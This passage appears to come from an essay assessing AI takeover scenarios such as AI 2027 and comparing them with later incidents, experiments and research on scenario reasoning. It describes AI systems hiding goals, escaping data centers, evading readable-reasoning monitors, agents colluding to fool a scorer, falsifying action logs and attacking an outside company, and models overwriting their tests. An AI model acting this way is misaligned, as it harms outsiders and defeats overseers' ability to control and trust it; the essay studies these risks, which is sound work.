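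Some of this appears earlier in *Colossus*, where the two computers join forces and then impose peace on their makers. Wei Dai argued in 2019 that AIs might easily coordinate by merging into one agent with their combined goals, and noted that people had discussed this since at least 2009. But in *AI 2027* the governments agree to the merger and supervise it, because it looks like arms control to them.

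The treaty is a sham that betrays both countries in the race ending and only China's leaders in the slowdown ending. In both endings, inspectors would see two governments installing the agreed system on schedule. Arms inspectors normally look for cheating, but here nobody needs to cheat, so people would have to check the shared system's goals before anyone installs it, using tools that neither AI built. It would be a warning sign if two rival AIs, each supposedly loyal to its own side, both favored the same design. The combination requires precautions that its parts don't, so it counts as a new link, at least until someone finds an earlier version.

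Readers disagree about whether the AIs would make such a deal. In *AI 2027*, the stronger side simply takes a larger share, but *AI 2027 Response* finds this cooperation implausible because one AI is so much more powerful than the other and bargaining has drawbacks. The team used Consensus-1 again in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where two American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain. According to a reader's comment on that scenario, the treaty limits Agent-4 to 25% of the resources in space and a Chinese AI to 50%, and people can trade in the rest. The idea evidently also works with different competitors, though the same team wrote both scenarios.

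| Mechanism | Earlier statement | What *AI 2027* adds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Good, 1965 | Estimates of the speed | Illustration |
| Models stop reasoning in readable language | Jones, 1966; Lanham, 2022 | A commercial reason to switch, and a date | Illustration |
| An AI shapes its successor's aims | Omohundro, 2008; Carlsmith, 2023 | An AI unsure of its own goals | Illustration |
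| Hacking matters first between states | Bostrom, 2014, on hacking in general | A claim about order | Forecast, not a failure mechanism |
| A few insiders hold control | Lewis, 1943 | Routes to a power grab, and some defenses | Illustration |
| Rival AIs design a treaty's enforcer | Jones, 1966; Dai, 2019 | Arms control as cover for the merger | New link |

### What one of the writers learned

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists ten subjects on which working on the scenario changed his mind. Five of the six mechanisms above appear there in some form, all except an AI shaping its successor.

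Many of the ideas that were new to Alexander were already familiar in the field. He took the heading "Ten people on the inside" from an earlier LessWrong post. If AI research speeds up as much as it does in the story, there is no time for a grassroots campaign or a new law, so safety depends on a company's leaders, its alignment team and whether its staff are willing to complain. This made him oppose campaigns urging safety-minded people to quit AI companies. It also made him more supportive of companies publishing the case for their systems' safety, which would raise the number of people examining their plans from tens to hundreds.

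His comments on treaties go a little further. He asks whether AIs could agree to edit one another so that they *want* to comply, whether this could end war, and whether people might overdo it and get stuck with a regime they never intended. These questions are close to the new link and are evidence that at least one of the writers saw the danger in the device.

The most interesting item may be the one on open-source AI, which many people hope will keep the leading companies in check. When Alexander wrote, he put open models a year or two behind the leading ones, and the scenario's whole intelligence explosion also takes a year or two. So when the leading AIs pass human level, the open ones are only somewhat better than the best AIs of 2025, which is too late to be much of a check. Anyone could have compared those two numbers, but they had no particular reason to until the scenario put both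 on one timeline. The conclusion is also easy to revise, since with a gap of only three months the open models might arrive in time.

None of this shows that writing the story produced the ideas. Alexander joined to rewrite material his co-authors had already worked out, so he may have learned from them much as any careful reader would. He also still doubts some of it, such as superintelligences converting factories to robot production in about a year, though he says his objections rest only on vague heuristics.

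### Readers who weren't surprised

Manuel, who reposted half of *AI 2027* on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it the best-researched report on a plausible AI risk scenario that Manuel knew of. Another reader found it very ordinary, which is compatible with Manuel's praise for the research. This reader admired Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario as surprisingly prescient, but thought the new one mostly reflected what well-informed people already expected.

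Kokotajlo guessed that about two-thirds of the difference came from the reader having learned more about AI since 2021. He thought the rest came from *AI 2027* really being more cautious. It had several authors, limited space and far more scrutiny, and the team deleted many subplots and "cute and cool ideas". Some of those may have been bad ideas, but the deleted subplots, which nobody can read, could be more useful than the finished scenario for finding mechanisms nobody has thought of.

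Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was much more enthusiastic. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he calls the scenario really impressive and says the race ending is the only realistic path in it. He thinks the slowdown needs "wildly optimistic miracles". He still finds the story too smooth. Real history includes wars, scandals and strange laws, but any particular one is unlikely, so a writer who always chooses the likeliest next event leaves them all out.

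Harms's own version is messier, and it includes a possible mechanism that *AI 2027* lacks, though he gives it only half a sentence. In a huge organization made of AIs, something that one group reads might set off a rebellion, and the rebels would then try to talk the others into joining. Researchers had already shown in 2024 that a malicious message could copy itself from one AI email assistant to another, but in Harms's version nobody has to write the message on purpose. This may be a new step in how a takeover could happen, and it suggests keeping parts of such an organization isolated from one another.

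Harms also objects to Agent-4's patience. Kokotajlo and colleagues say it has no reason to escape from its data center, because if it stays and looks trustworthy, OpenBrain will let it design Agent-5. Harms replies that Agent-4 will have read *AI 2027*, including the ending in which the committee shuts it down, and will want insurance. Kokotajlo's team concedes in a footnote that they could be wrong, for example because aligning a successor might be too difficult or because the race with China might make the penalty for a failed escape mild. *AI 2027 Response* adds that Agent-4 might stall instead of building a replacement it couldn't be sure of.

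This disagreement affects how to guard the data center. Alarms for escape attempts might go off in time if Harms is right. But if the team is right, OpenBrain could lose control without triggering them, so the guards should pay more attention to who is working on the next model's aims.

Harms also noticed a possible remedy. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 solely to keep Agent-4 safe and able to decide later, rather than trying to give it a complete set of values. Harms asks why the humans don't similarly try to make an AI whose central aim is to let people correct it. He had already proposed this the year before, and the story gave him a good example.

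### U3 and Sable

Two other takeover stories from 2025 do less well on the novelty test. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) came out in February, two months before *AI 2027*. In it, an AI called U3 gains hidden control of its creators' computers, undermines their safety measures, and spreads to rival countries and unsupervised networks. It then uses fabricated intelligence to start a war between major powers, releases engineered diseases, and rebuilds from hidden industrial bases with the help of human collaborators. The few survivors live in enclosures that U3 manages.

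The war is the most distinctive step because it turns U3's strongest opponents against each other, though Clymer combines ideas from two earlier stories. In the 1991 film *Terminator 2*, the AI Skynet launches missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home. In one version of Critch's Flash War, human officers retaliate on the basis of false information from an AI, though by accident. Clymer's story suggests that governments should check what an AI tells them about an enemy against independent sources before acting on it. Critch's story had already suggested this, so Clymer's illustrates a known lesson.

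*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a story about an AI called Sable. A company called Galvanic has Sable work on hard mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Sable doesn't do most of its thinking in human language, and it works out that it could get more of what it wants without its developers. It behaves well, escapes, acquires money and human helpers, and spreads a disease that makes people depend on AI for treatment. It puts off building a smarter AI until it knows how to make one that shares its aims.

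That delay is the main difference from *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 solves the same problem in a couple of months. The delay has a precedent in the legal scholar Peter Salib's 2024 argument that AIs might not want to improve themselves, for much the same reason that people should worry about building them. The rest of the story is a treacherous turn followed by an escape.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they are confident only about the ending, much as someone playing a strong chess program can predict who will win but not the moves. Kokotajlo and colleagues make the same comparison, but say their project would have lost much of its value if they had written only that a superintelligence would find some way to win.

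### What joining known mechanisms can show

Researchers tend to study these mechanisms one at a time, but a real AI company might face all of them in the same month. The six mechanisms form 15 pairs, and a safeguard against one may work only if another is under control. A story can show these interactions, which is the best argument for counting a story about known dangers as research. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that describing the whole scenario made them notice connections they had missed, but their introduction gives no examples.

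The slowdown ending of AI 2027 includes a precaution worth testing. In October 2027, OpenBrain trains Safer-1 to reason in readable English so that researchers can spot misalignment. By November, some members of the new leadership are daydreaming about taking over the world, and one way to do it would be to give the AIs a secret loyalty. But an AI with a secret loyalty also has to think about it, so anyone who can read its reasoning can look for signs of that plot as well as misalignment, which makes takeover harder for both the AIs and the leadership.

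Critch's technique of changing one part of a story at a time shows the limits of this safeguard. The plotters can hide if the models go back to neuralese, or if the models reason in English but only the plotters can read the logs. *AI 2027* avoids the second problem by letting every committee member see the logs of everyone's conversations with the models, but that is a separate rule, which another company might not adopt. If the plotter is a chief executive whom the models already obey, there is no secret loyalty to detect, and the models' reasoning will show only that they are following orders.

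So readable reasoning protects people from a secret power grab if rivals or outsiders can read it too, and does much less against an open one. This protection is narrower than the scenario suggests, but an official who thinks misaligned AI is science fiction may still worry about what a competitor is telling the machines to do, and would have a selfish reason to demand readable reasoning. The connection between readable reasoning and power grabs is therefore probably another new link. The plot helped by putting the executives and the models in the same building at the same time, although a short essay could have made the same point.

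The story also shows transparency becoming a weaker protection against secret loyalties. By February 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-3, which is far more capable than Safer-1 but no longer fully transparent. This makes secret loyalties easier to hide just as the AI becomes powerful enough to be worth stealing.

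## How the stories compare with later events and experiments

A failure story can be right about when something happens, what AI can do by then, or how the harm comes about. It can easily get one of these right and the others wrong. Suppose that in 2029 a company misses a takeover attempt by its models because it can no longer read their reasoning. *AI 2027* would have been right about how the harm came about, but two years too early.

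Only accuracy about mechanisms is direct evidence that a story has discovered a way AI could go wrong. People can check older texts to see whether an idea was new, but they need events or experiments to test whether it is true. Accurate dates and capabilities are indirect evidence, because they suggest that the writers understand the technology and that their other claims deserve consideration. Most published gradings cover dates and capabilities, probably because these are much easier to score.

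### What Kokotajlo foresaw in 2021

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Clara Collier of the magazine *Asterisk* goes through it with him. She picks out passages and, without a scoring rule, they discuss how well each has held up, so Kokotajlo helps judge his own predictions.

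Much of the story held up. In it, excitement about AI builds through 2023, and revenue covers training costs of over $100 million. The United States and China fight over computer chips, though two years later than they really did. By 2025, developers care less about making models bigger than about letting them run longer before they answer, in "bureaucracies" where several copies divide up the work and check one another. These resemble what people now call AI agents. The story also describes models writing "notes to self", which is roughly chain of thought. Its writer says he repeatedly asked what the obvious next step would be with the technology already available, and that he was somewhat lucky with the exact years.

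He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse, and new factories opened late. He also thought language models would become agents by learning to play games such as Diplomacy. Developers used coding, mathematics and web research instead. He hadn't considered that processing a video game's images would cost a lot and bring in little money, and he told Collier he should have done more arithmetic on the business side.

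Kokotajlo was most wrong about propaganda. In his story, political groups use AI to produce and test propaganda on a huge scale, AI censors keep out unwelcome views, and by 2026 American liberals and conservatives use entirely separate technology. In reality, Elon Musk bought Twitter and many people on the left stayed there. Kokotajlo thinks he extrapolated from 2021, when technology companies seemed eager to influence politics, and that this later became unfashionable. The story may have correctly predicted what AI could do but overestimated how many powerful people would want to use it this way.

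He isn't sure the prediction was wrong. The people who run bot farms don't publish their results, so he thinks the effect could be as big as he predicted without anyone realizing. That is possible, but a prediction of political upheaval shouldn't count as correct if nobody can detect the upheaval.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project in February, is Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo's assessment of their own story, *AI 2027*. They used 15 numerical predictions to estimate how fast the world was moving compared with the story, with 100% meaning on schedule and 50% meaning half as fast. They concluded that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

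That figure depends partly on how Lifland and Kokotajlo took the average. They grouped the predictions into categories and combined the results for each category. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a higher figure, 75%, and the median is 84%. They preferred to group the predictions because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which they thought was a weaker indicator of the pace of AI than the other measures, and grouping gave it less weight.

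The story's individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software problems, the story had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of in June as the story predicted.

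The forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research got the strangest result, at just 17%. A post on the blog Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that nobody can observe this speedup directly, and that they had since lowered their estimate of how large it was when *AI 2027* came out. They said it had grown about as quickly as they expected, but from a lower starting point, so the bad grade mostly reflects their revised estimate for early 2025.

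To check the predictions without numbers, they went through the text sentence by sentence, wrote verdicts such as "seems correct", and found most of the predictions on schedule. But OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals in the story, and they judged the real gap between the top American companies to be two months at most. They admitted that some sentences described things that were already true when they published the story. They also couldn't decide whether the story was right that 2025 would bring no unprovoked outburst as extreme as Sydney's. That July, xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself MechaHitler, partly because users prompted it and partly on its own.

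In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put overall progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Progress is still slower than the scenario predicted, but faster than most other forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. The general public, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) had all expected less progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly expected slightly too much.

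Someone with no connection to *AI 2027* keeps a tracker of 53 of its predictions. AI agents collect the evidence, and the owner approves each change of status. In April 2026 the tracker listed 27 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as too early to test. The owner concluded that risks were arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. For example, SWE-bench scores were behind the prediction, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities about a year before Agent-2 shows similar skill in the story.

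Only 3 of the 53 predictions were ahead of schedule, which is very little evidence for this pattern. The example may also just show that SWE-bench was the wrong benchmark to watch, since finding vulnerabilities is itself a capability. If the pattern were real, it would be important, because people who watch only capabilities would get their warning too late.

All these grades also cover the early, uneventful part of the story. A commenter on Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* is really two stories, one in which life goes on fairly normally until early 2027 and one in which AI suddenly takes over most office work. Accurate predictions in the first don't show that the second will happen. Nearly all the failure mechanisms are in the second story, so even a perfect grade for 2025 would be little evidence about them.

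### A model that reads about rogue AI

Part of "What 2026 Looks Like" describes how chatbots learn to talk about themselves. Kokotajlo told Collier that he thought to ask about this only because he had written the scenario up to that point. In the story, people ask chatbots whether they have feelings, companies train them to give dull denials, and competition then pushes the companies toward more interesting answers. This was partly right, but users who disliked the official answers also coaxed out stranger ones and posted them online, where they became training text for later models. Kokotajlo says he doesn't deserve credit for predicting that feedback loop.

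Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) came closer. In the story, a researcher starts training an AI called HQU and goes out drinking. Overnight, HQU works out that it is an agent being trained for reward. It then reads an old web page about a treacherous turn by an evil AI named Clippy. The company had removed politically sensitive words from the training text but hadn't thought to remove "paperclip".

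HQU predicts text partly by working out what kind of character is speaking. Clippy's situation closely resembles HQU's, so HQU assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy. It also calculates that Clippy could get an enormous reward by seizing the computers that give out rewards, so even this tiny probability shifts HQU's choices toward what Clippy would do. HQU then treats those choices as evidence that it is Clippy. The probability rises to 0.1% and continues to grow until HQU breaks into another computer and copies itself there.

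The failure mechanism is that a model learns from text how AIs behave, applies this to itself, and then treats its own behavior as confirmation. Parts of this were already known. Bostrom had described the treacherous turn, and the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948. By 2022, people also knew that language models continue a text in the manner in which it began, so careless code leads to more careless code. Joining these ideas looks like a new link under the novelty test. It suggests checking what the training text teaches a model about AI, a precaution that doesn't follow from the treacherous turn alone. However, an earlier forum comment could easily have made the same link, since people had been discussing language models and AI risk together for years.

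Experiments have since tested the first step. In early 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model on invented documents that described Claude as often cheating to get reward but didn't show how. The model became more likely to flatter and deceive, and it occasionally tried to overwrite the tests for its own code. Ordinary safety training then removed the worst of these behaviors.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text after they had used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, including evil AIs in science fiction. The other two learned from ordinary web text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs faced a difficult choice. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These documents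 included mock research papers, news articles, science-fiction passages and film plots.

The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of situations, with one aligned and one misaligned answer to choose from. One question comes from the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 designs its successor. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would spread. The models chose the misaligned answer this often:

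| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

A model answering at random would choose the misaligned answer half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% could partly mean that the model's answers became more random. The rise also didn't spread to the held-back questions. After all four models had the same further training in helpfulness and safety, the one trained on the bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a habit may be easier to train away when a model has learned it clearly. They also mention that other ways of adding the documents left a lasting increase in misaligned answers.

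The good examples had a much clearer effect, which extended to the held-back questions and persisted after the further training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

So training text about AI does seem to affect how a model predicts an AI will behave. But the experiment measured answers on a test, not actions such as breaking into a computer, and its models were far smaller than the leading ones. It also didn't test the step that makes Branwen's story frightening, where the AI watches itself act and becomes more convinced that it is the villain. And because the filter removed sensible discussion along with the science fiction, the 31% figure doesn't show how much difference failure stories make by themselves.

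This is a weak argument against publishing failure stories. The bad examples came to about 5.5 billion tokens, as much text as some 40,000 novels of 100,000 words (about 130,000 tokens) each. Famous stories have more influence than their length suggests, because people copy, summarize and argue about them. But developers choose their models' training data, and adding good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI. Writers can help with little effort by marking their stories so that developers can filter them out, or by adding an ending in which an AI behaves well for believable reasons. If writers kept a new failure mechanism secret, the people who could guard against it wouldn't learn about it.

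### When a resemblance counts

In hindsight, people can find a story that resembles almost any real incident. Suppose a collection has 50 stories with ten loosely described events in each, and each event has a 1% chance of resembling a given incident by luck. The chance that at least one of the 500 events resembles that incident is over 99%.

*AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows how easily this happens. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the timelines for *AI 2027*, compared passages from the scenario with news from the following year. It admitted it could not measure how many details were right. In one passage, "AI safety sympathizers" lose their positions because people fear they will become whistleblowers. FutureSearch compared this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused some of its demands. Both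 involve a government and people worried about safety, but protecting employees who might leak a memo is quite different from protecting a company in a contract dispute.

Another comparison is much better because the story and the real case share a cause as well as a result. In *AI 2027*, training Agent-1 to write code also makes it a good hacker. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

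Under a stricter rule, a story would match an event only if it was published first and described both the step that made the event unusual and the reason for that step. The passage would also have to be specific enough not to fit a similar event with a different cause. Agent-1's hacking counts as a match under this rule, but the whistleblowers don't.

### Agents that worked together on a test

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had discovered a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would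 also check how they had got the answers. Hundreds of them organized research into fooling the scorer, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, sometimes after other agents pressured them. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained an action that differed from the recorded one, though the cases investigators noticed were small trials. When the agents wrote about their reasons for this, they were always trying to fool the automated scorer and never a human.

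The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They had around 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced this behavior, so the report is good evidence about what the agents did and wrote, but much weaker evidence about why they were inclined to do it.

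Many readers thought the HuggingFace hack followed a familiar story. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), by Mowshowitz, calls the incident "exactly what has been predicted" on several levels. It also points to a list by Cotra, one of the investigators, of the findings that surprised her. For instance, she had expected the agents to be after the answers.

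Whether anyone predicted the incident depends on which part is meant. In 1960, Wiener described machines that win by the score instead of doing what their makers wanted. The falsified records resemble Christiano's story about factories that collude with their auditors, except that his machines hide fraud from people. Harms came closest to predicting the cooperation, in half a sentence about AIs that read something, rebel and talk others into joining. But his AIs rebel against their organization, whereas the agents in the incident were still trying to get a good score. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4's copies share their thoughts over a channel that OpenBrain gave them, while OpenAI's agents made their own.

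No story discussed so far has AIs attack an outside company because it may hold clues about how somebody is grading them, which is the step that made this incident unusual. U3 and Sable break into computers to hide, spread or gather resources. The stories also don't have agents giving up their own scores so that others can learn to cheat. The incident as a whole therefore doesn't strictly match any of the stories, although several of its parts do.

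By the standards of the novelty test, this may be a new link that came from an event instead of a story. It also means that anyone who holds information about a test could become a target, even if they have nothing to do with the company running it. Testers should remove impossible tasks, since these gave many agents a reason to look for a way around the scorer. They should also check whether agents in separate tests know things they could only have learned from each other.

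Mowshowitz adds that if someone had posted this as fiction on LessWrong, readers would have dismissed it as too on the nose. If he is right, the critics who are supposed to make failure stories more realistic would have rejected a story that matched real events.

The words people use can also make an event look more like a story. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, say the agents debated, chose leaders and sacrificed themselves. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects to this sort of language because it treats software as human and hides important issues. The agents did coordinate and hand out assignments, so some of the comparison is fair. But "the agents chose leaders" could also describe dozens of fictional robot uprisings. Testers can learn more about what to fix from a specific description such as "the agents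 attacked a company to learn how a test was scored", which fits hardly any of those stories.

### Claude models that thought they were in a simulation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, also from hacking tests, in which Claude models got into real outside systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them online. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

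Anthropic changed its explanation as it learned more. In its first account, on July 30, it emphasized that the models had a false belief, and noted that these tests often include realistic details, so a realistic target wouldn't have proved that anything was wrong. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), the company blamed poor security and two problems in the models themselves: motivated reasoning, where a model talks itself into a convenient belief, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

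The September assessment gives the strongest evidence for this. In one case, a model kept writing that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and it acted as though it knew it was. When researchers edited the transcript to make this more obvious, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and attacked anyway. Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned, but said the models were always trying to solve the exercise.

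The obvious precedent is Orson Scott Card's 1985 novel *Ender's Game*, in which officers tell a boy that he is fighting simulated battles when he is really commanding a fleet. He wipes out an alien species and is horrified when he learns the truth. The match had failed by September, though it would have looked excellent in July because a capable agent does terrible harm after the people in charge tell it that nothing is real. Ender has no good evidence that the battles are real, and telling him the truth would probably have stopped him, but Claude Mythos 5 carried on when the researchers made the truth clearer to it.

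The film *WarGames* (1983) is a little closer. Its military computer plays out a nuclear war with access to real missiles and doesn't distinguish between a game and a real war. That is a good reason to keep exercises away from real systems, which would also have prevented Anthropic's incidents. But the computer doesn't need to explain away any evidence, so the film doesn't show the motivated reasoning found in those incidents. Anthropic had already described that reasoning, and the willingness to do harm for a narrow task, in earlier system cards, the technical reports it publishes with its models. Its researchers had found both by observing the models.

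## How the story form limits what gets imagined

Writers had spent years imagining AIs that cheat, hack and cooperate before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Yet none of the stories that have been compared with that incident showed AIs attacking an outside company to learn how they were being graded. The writers may have been unlucky, but the story form may also steer people toward certain kinds of failure and make those failures seem likelier than they are. Psychologists have studied parts of this problem since the 1970s, using examples such as floods, smugglers and cars that won't start.

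### Why a cause makes an outcome sound likelier

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations, both in 1983, and their average answer was 0.47%.

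Those answers can't both be right. Every future that contains an invasion and a suspension also contains a suspension, so

P(invasion and suspension) ≤ P(suspension).

No individual forecaster broke this rule, because each saw only one version of the question. Readers of *AI 2027* are in much the same position. They see the outcome together with the events that lead to it, and nobody asks them how likely the outcome alone is.

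The added detail has the strongest effect when it supplies a cause. In another test, 58% of 115 students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When Tversky and Kahneman made the man over 55 a second, unrelated person, the error rate fell to 29%, presumably because one man's age can't explain another man's heart attack.

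Tversky and Kahneman also described a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation. Some students ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee, and others the possibility that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police. In the first group, 23% thought the killing was more likely than his being a drug addict, compared with 50% in the second. They found that mentioning a motive tends to make an act seem more likely when the motive explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself, and doesn't come to mind until somebody mentions it.

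This is a problem for anyone looking for new failure mechanisms, because a mechanism that nobody has stated doesn't easily come to mind. The stories that do best on the novelty test may therefore also inflate readers' estimates the most. Few people would have thought of an arms-control treaty as a route to extinction before they read about Consensus-1, but afterwards the idea sounds almost natural.

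Some psychologists think the experiments mostly show a misunderstanding, since "probable" can mean something closer to "believable" in everyday speech. But people also made the error when the question didn't use the word. Tversky and Kahneman asked 59 students to bet on a sequence of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The students could choose red-green-red-red-red or the same sequence with a green added at the end, and 63% chose the longer one, which can't come up unless the shorter one does. People can usually see the mistake if somebody explains it. When another group read an argument for each side of a similar choice, 76% picked the correct argument.

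Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. A search for mechanisms requires only the first two uses.

### Ten likely steps and many possible paths

If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11% (0.8¹⁰). A reader may agree with every step and conclude that the ending is likely. For the whole story to have a 50% chance, each step would need a probability of about 93%.

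Carlsmith used this kind of arithmetic in a 2021 report on whether AI that seeks power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the argument into six steps and gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Soares, who later co-wrote the story about Sable, argued in 2022 that this gets the problem backwards. He thinks disaster can come about in many ways, while survival requires many things to go right. If survival requires ten things, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival is about 11%. Anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by writing it as a list of requirements, so people first have to work out which outcome actually has many requirements.

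The number of paths matters too. If there are ten separate ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

So every story about a particular path can be unlikely while the harm itself is quite likely. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios make an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome, such as the failure of a careful plan, that can happen in many unlikely ways. A detailed story can therefore make people overestimate the probability of its path and underestimate all the others.

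But the 40% assumes that the paths are independent, and paths in AI stories often share a step. Suppose all ten require an AI with aims its developers didn't intend, and there is a 20% chance that anybody builds one. Each path then has a 25% chance once such an AI exists, which still makes 5% overall. The total is now

0.2 × (1 − 0.75¹⁰) ≈ 0.19,

less than half of what it was. However many more paths somebody thinks of, it can't go above 20%.

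Which argument applies to a step depends on whether something else could replace it. Doubts about the Defense Department contract in *AI 2027* shouldn't lower anyone's estimate of the danger, because almost any other contract would do. Only a few things could replace the AI's unreadable reasoning, and nothing could replace its unintended aims, at least in a story about an AI that plans a takeover. The ten-step arithmetic applies in full to the story exactly as told, including its dates, but only the steps that can't be replaced limit the probability of the harm.

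Writers can abuse this reply by claiming that if their version hadn't happened, something else would have gone wrong. That is convincing only if they can describe what else would have happened. For example, a writer who can't think of a second way for an AI to escape from a data center has little reason to say there are dozens.

A low probability matters less for discovery than for forecasting, because a mechanism with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe would still be well worth knowing about. But people have limited attention, and a vivid risk with a 1% chance can distract them from a duller one with a 10% chance.

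### The causes nobody listed

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Fault trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that won't start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". People imagined 100 cases of a car not starting and divided them among the branches.

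People who saw the whole tree put about 8 of the 100 cases under "all other problems", and 39 under the starting system, ignition and vandalism combined. Another group saw the tree without those three branches. If this group had noticed what was missing, it would have put about 47 cases under "all other problems", but it put only 14 there. Most of the missing cases went under the remaining branches. Experienced mechanics also allowed too little for the missing branches.

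*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust completely. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: people may be unable to think of the missing causes, be unsure which causes belong under which branch, or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

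Any of these could affect someone who has read a dozen failure stories. The reader may assume that the dangers in those stories make up all of AI risk. Trust in the writers could make this worse. If a scenario is unusually well researched, the reader has more reason to think that the experts ruled out any danger it omits, though they may just have run out of room.

*Fault trees* also found that a branch seemed more important when the researchers split it in two. The stories of U3, Sable and Agent-4 are in effect three pieces of one branch, in which an AI hides its bad aims until it can win. Reading all three could make that danger seem more important than reading one long story would, even if the second and third add hardly any evidence.

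### Starting from the failure

Telling people that a failure has already happened can help them find missing causes. In a *premortem*, a method that the psychologist Gary Klein popularized, a team about to start a project imagines that the project has failed badly, and each member writes down why. Someone who writes a failure story knowing the ending in advance does the same thing on a larger scale.

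Klein supported the method with an experiment that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington published in 1989. He wrote that it found a 30% increase in people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". But as Collins points out in *The premortem*, the increase of about 30% was in the number of reasons people gave, and the researchers didn't assess whether those reasons were any good.

The experiment's other result may matter more for stories. Mitchell and her colleagues tested separately the effects of an event being in the past and of its being certain, which usually go together. Setting the event in the past made little difference, but treating it as certain led people to give longer explanations, in which a larger share of the reasons were particular events instead of general conditions.

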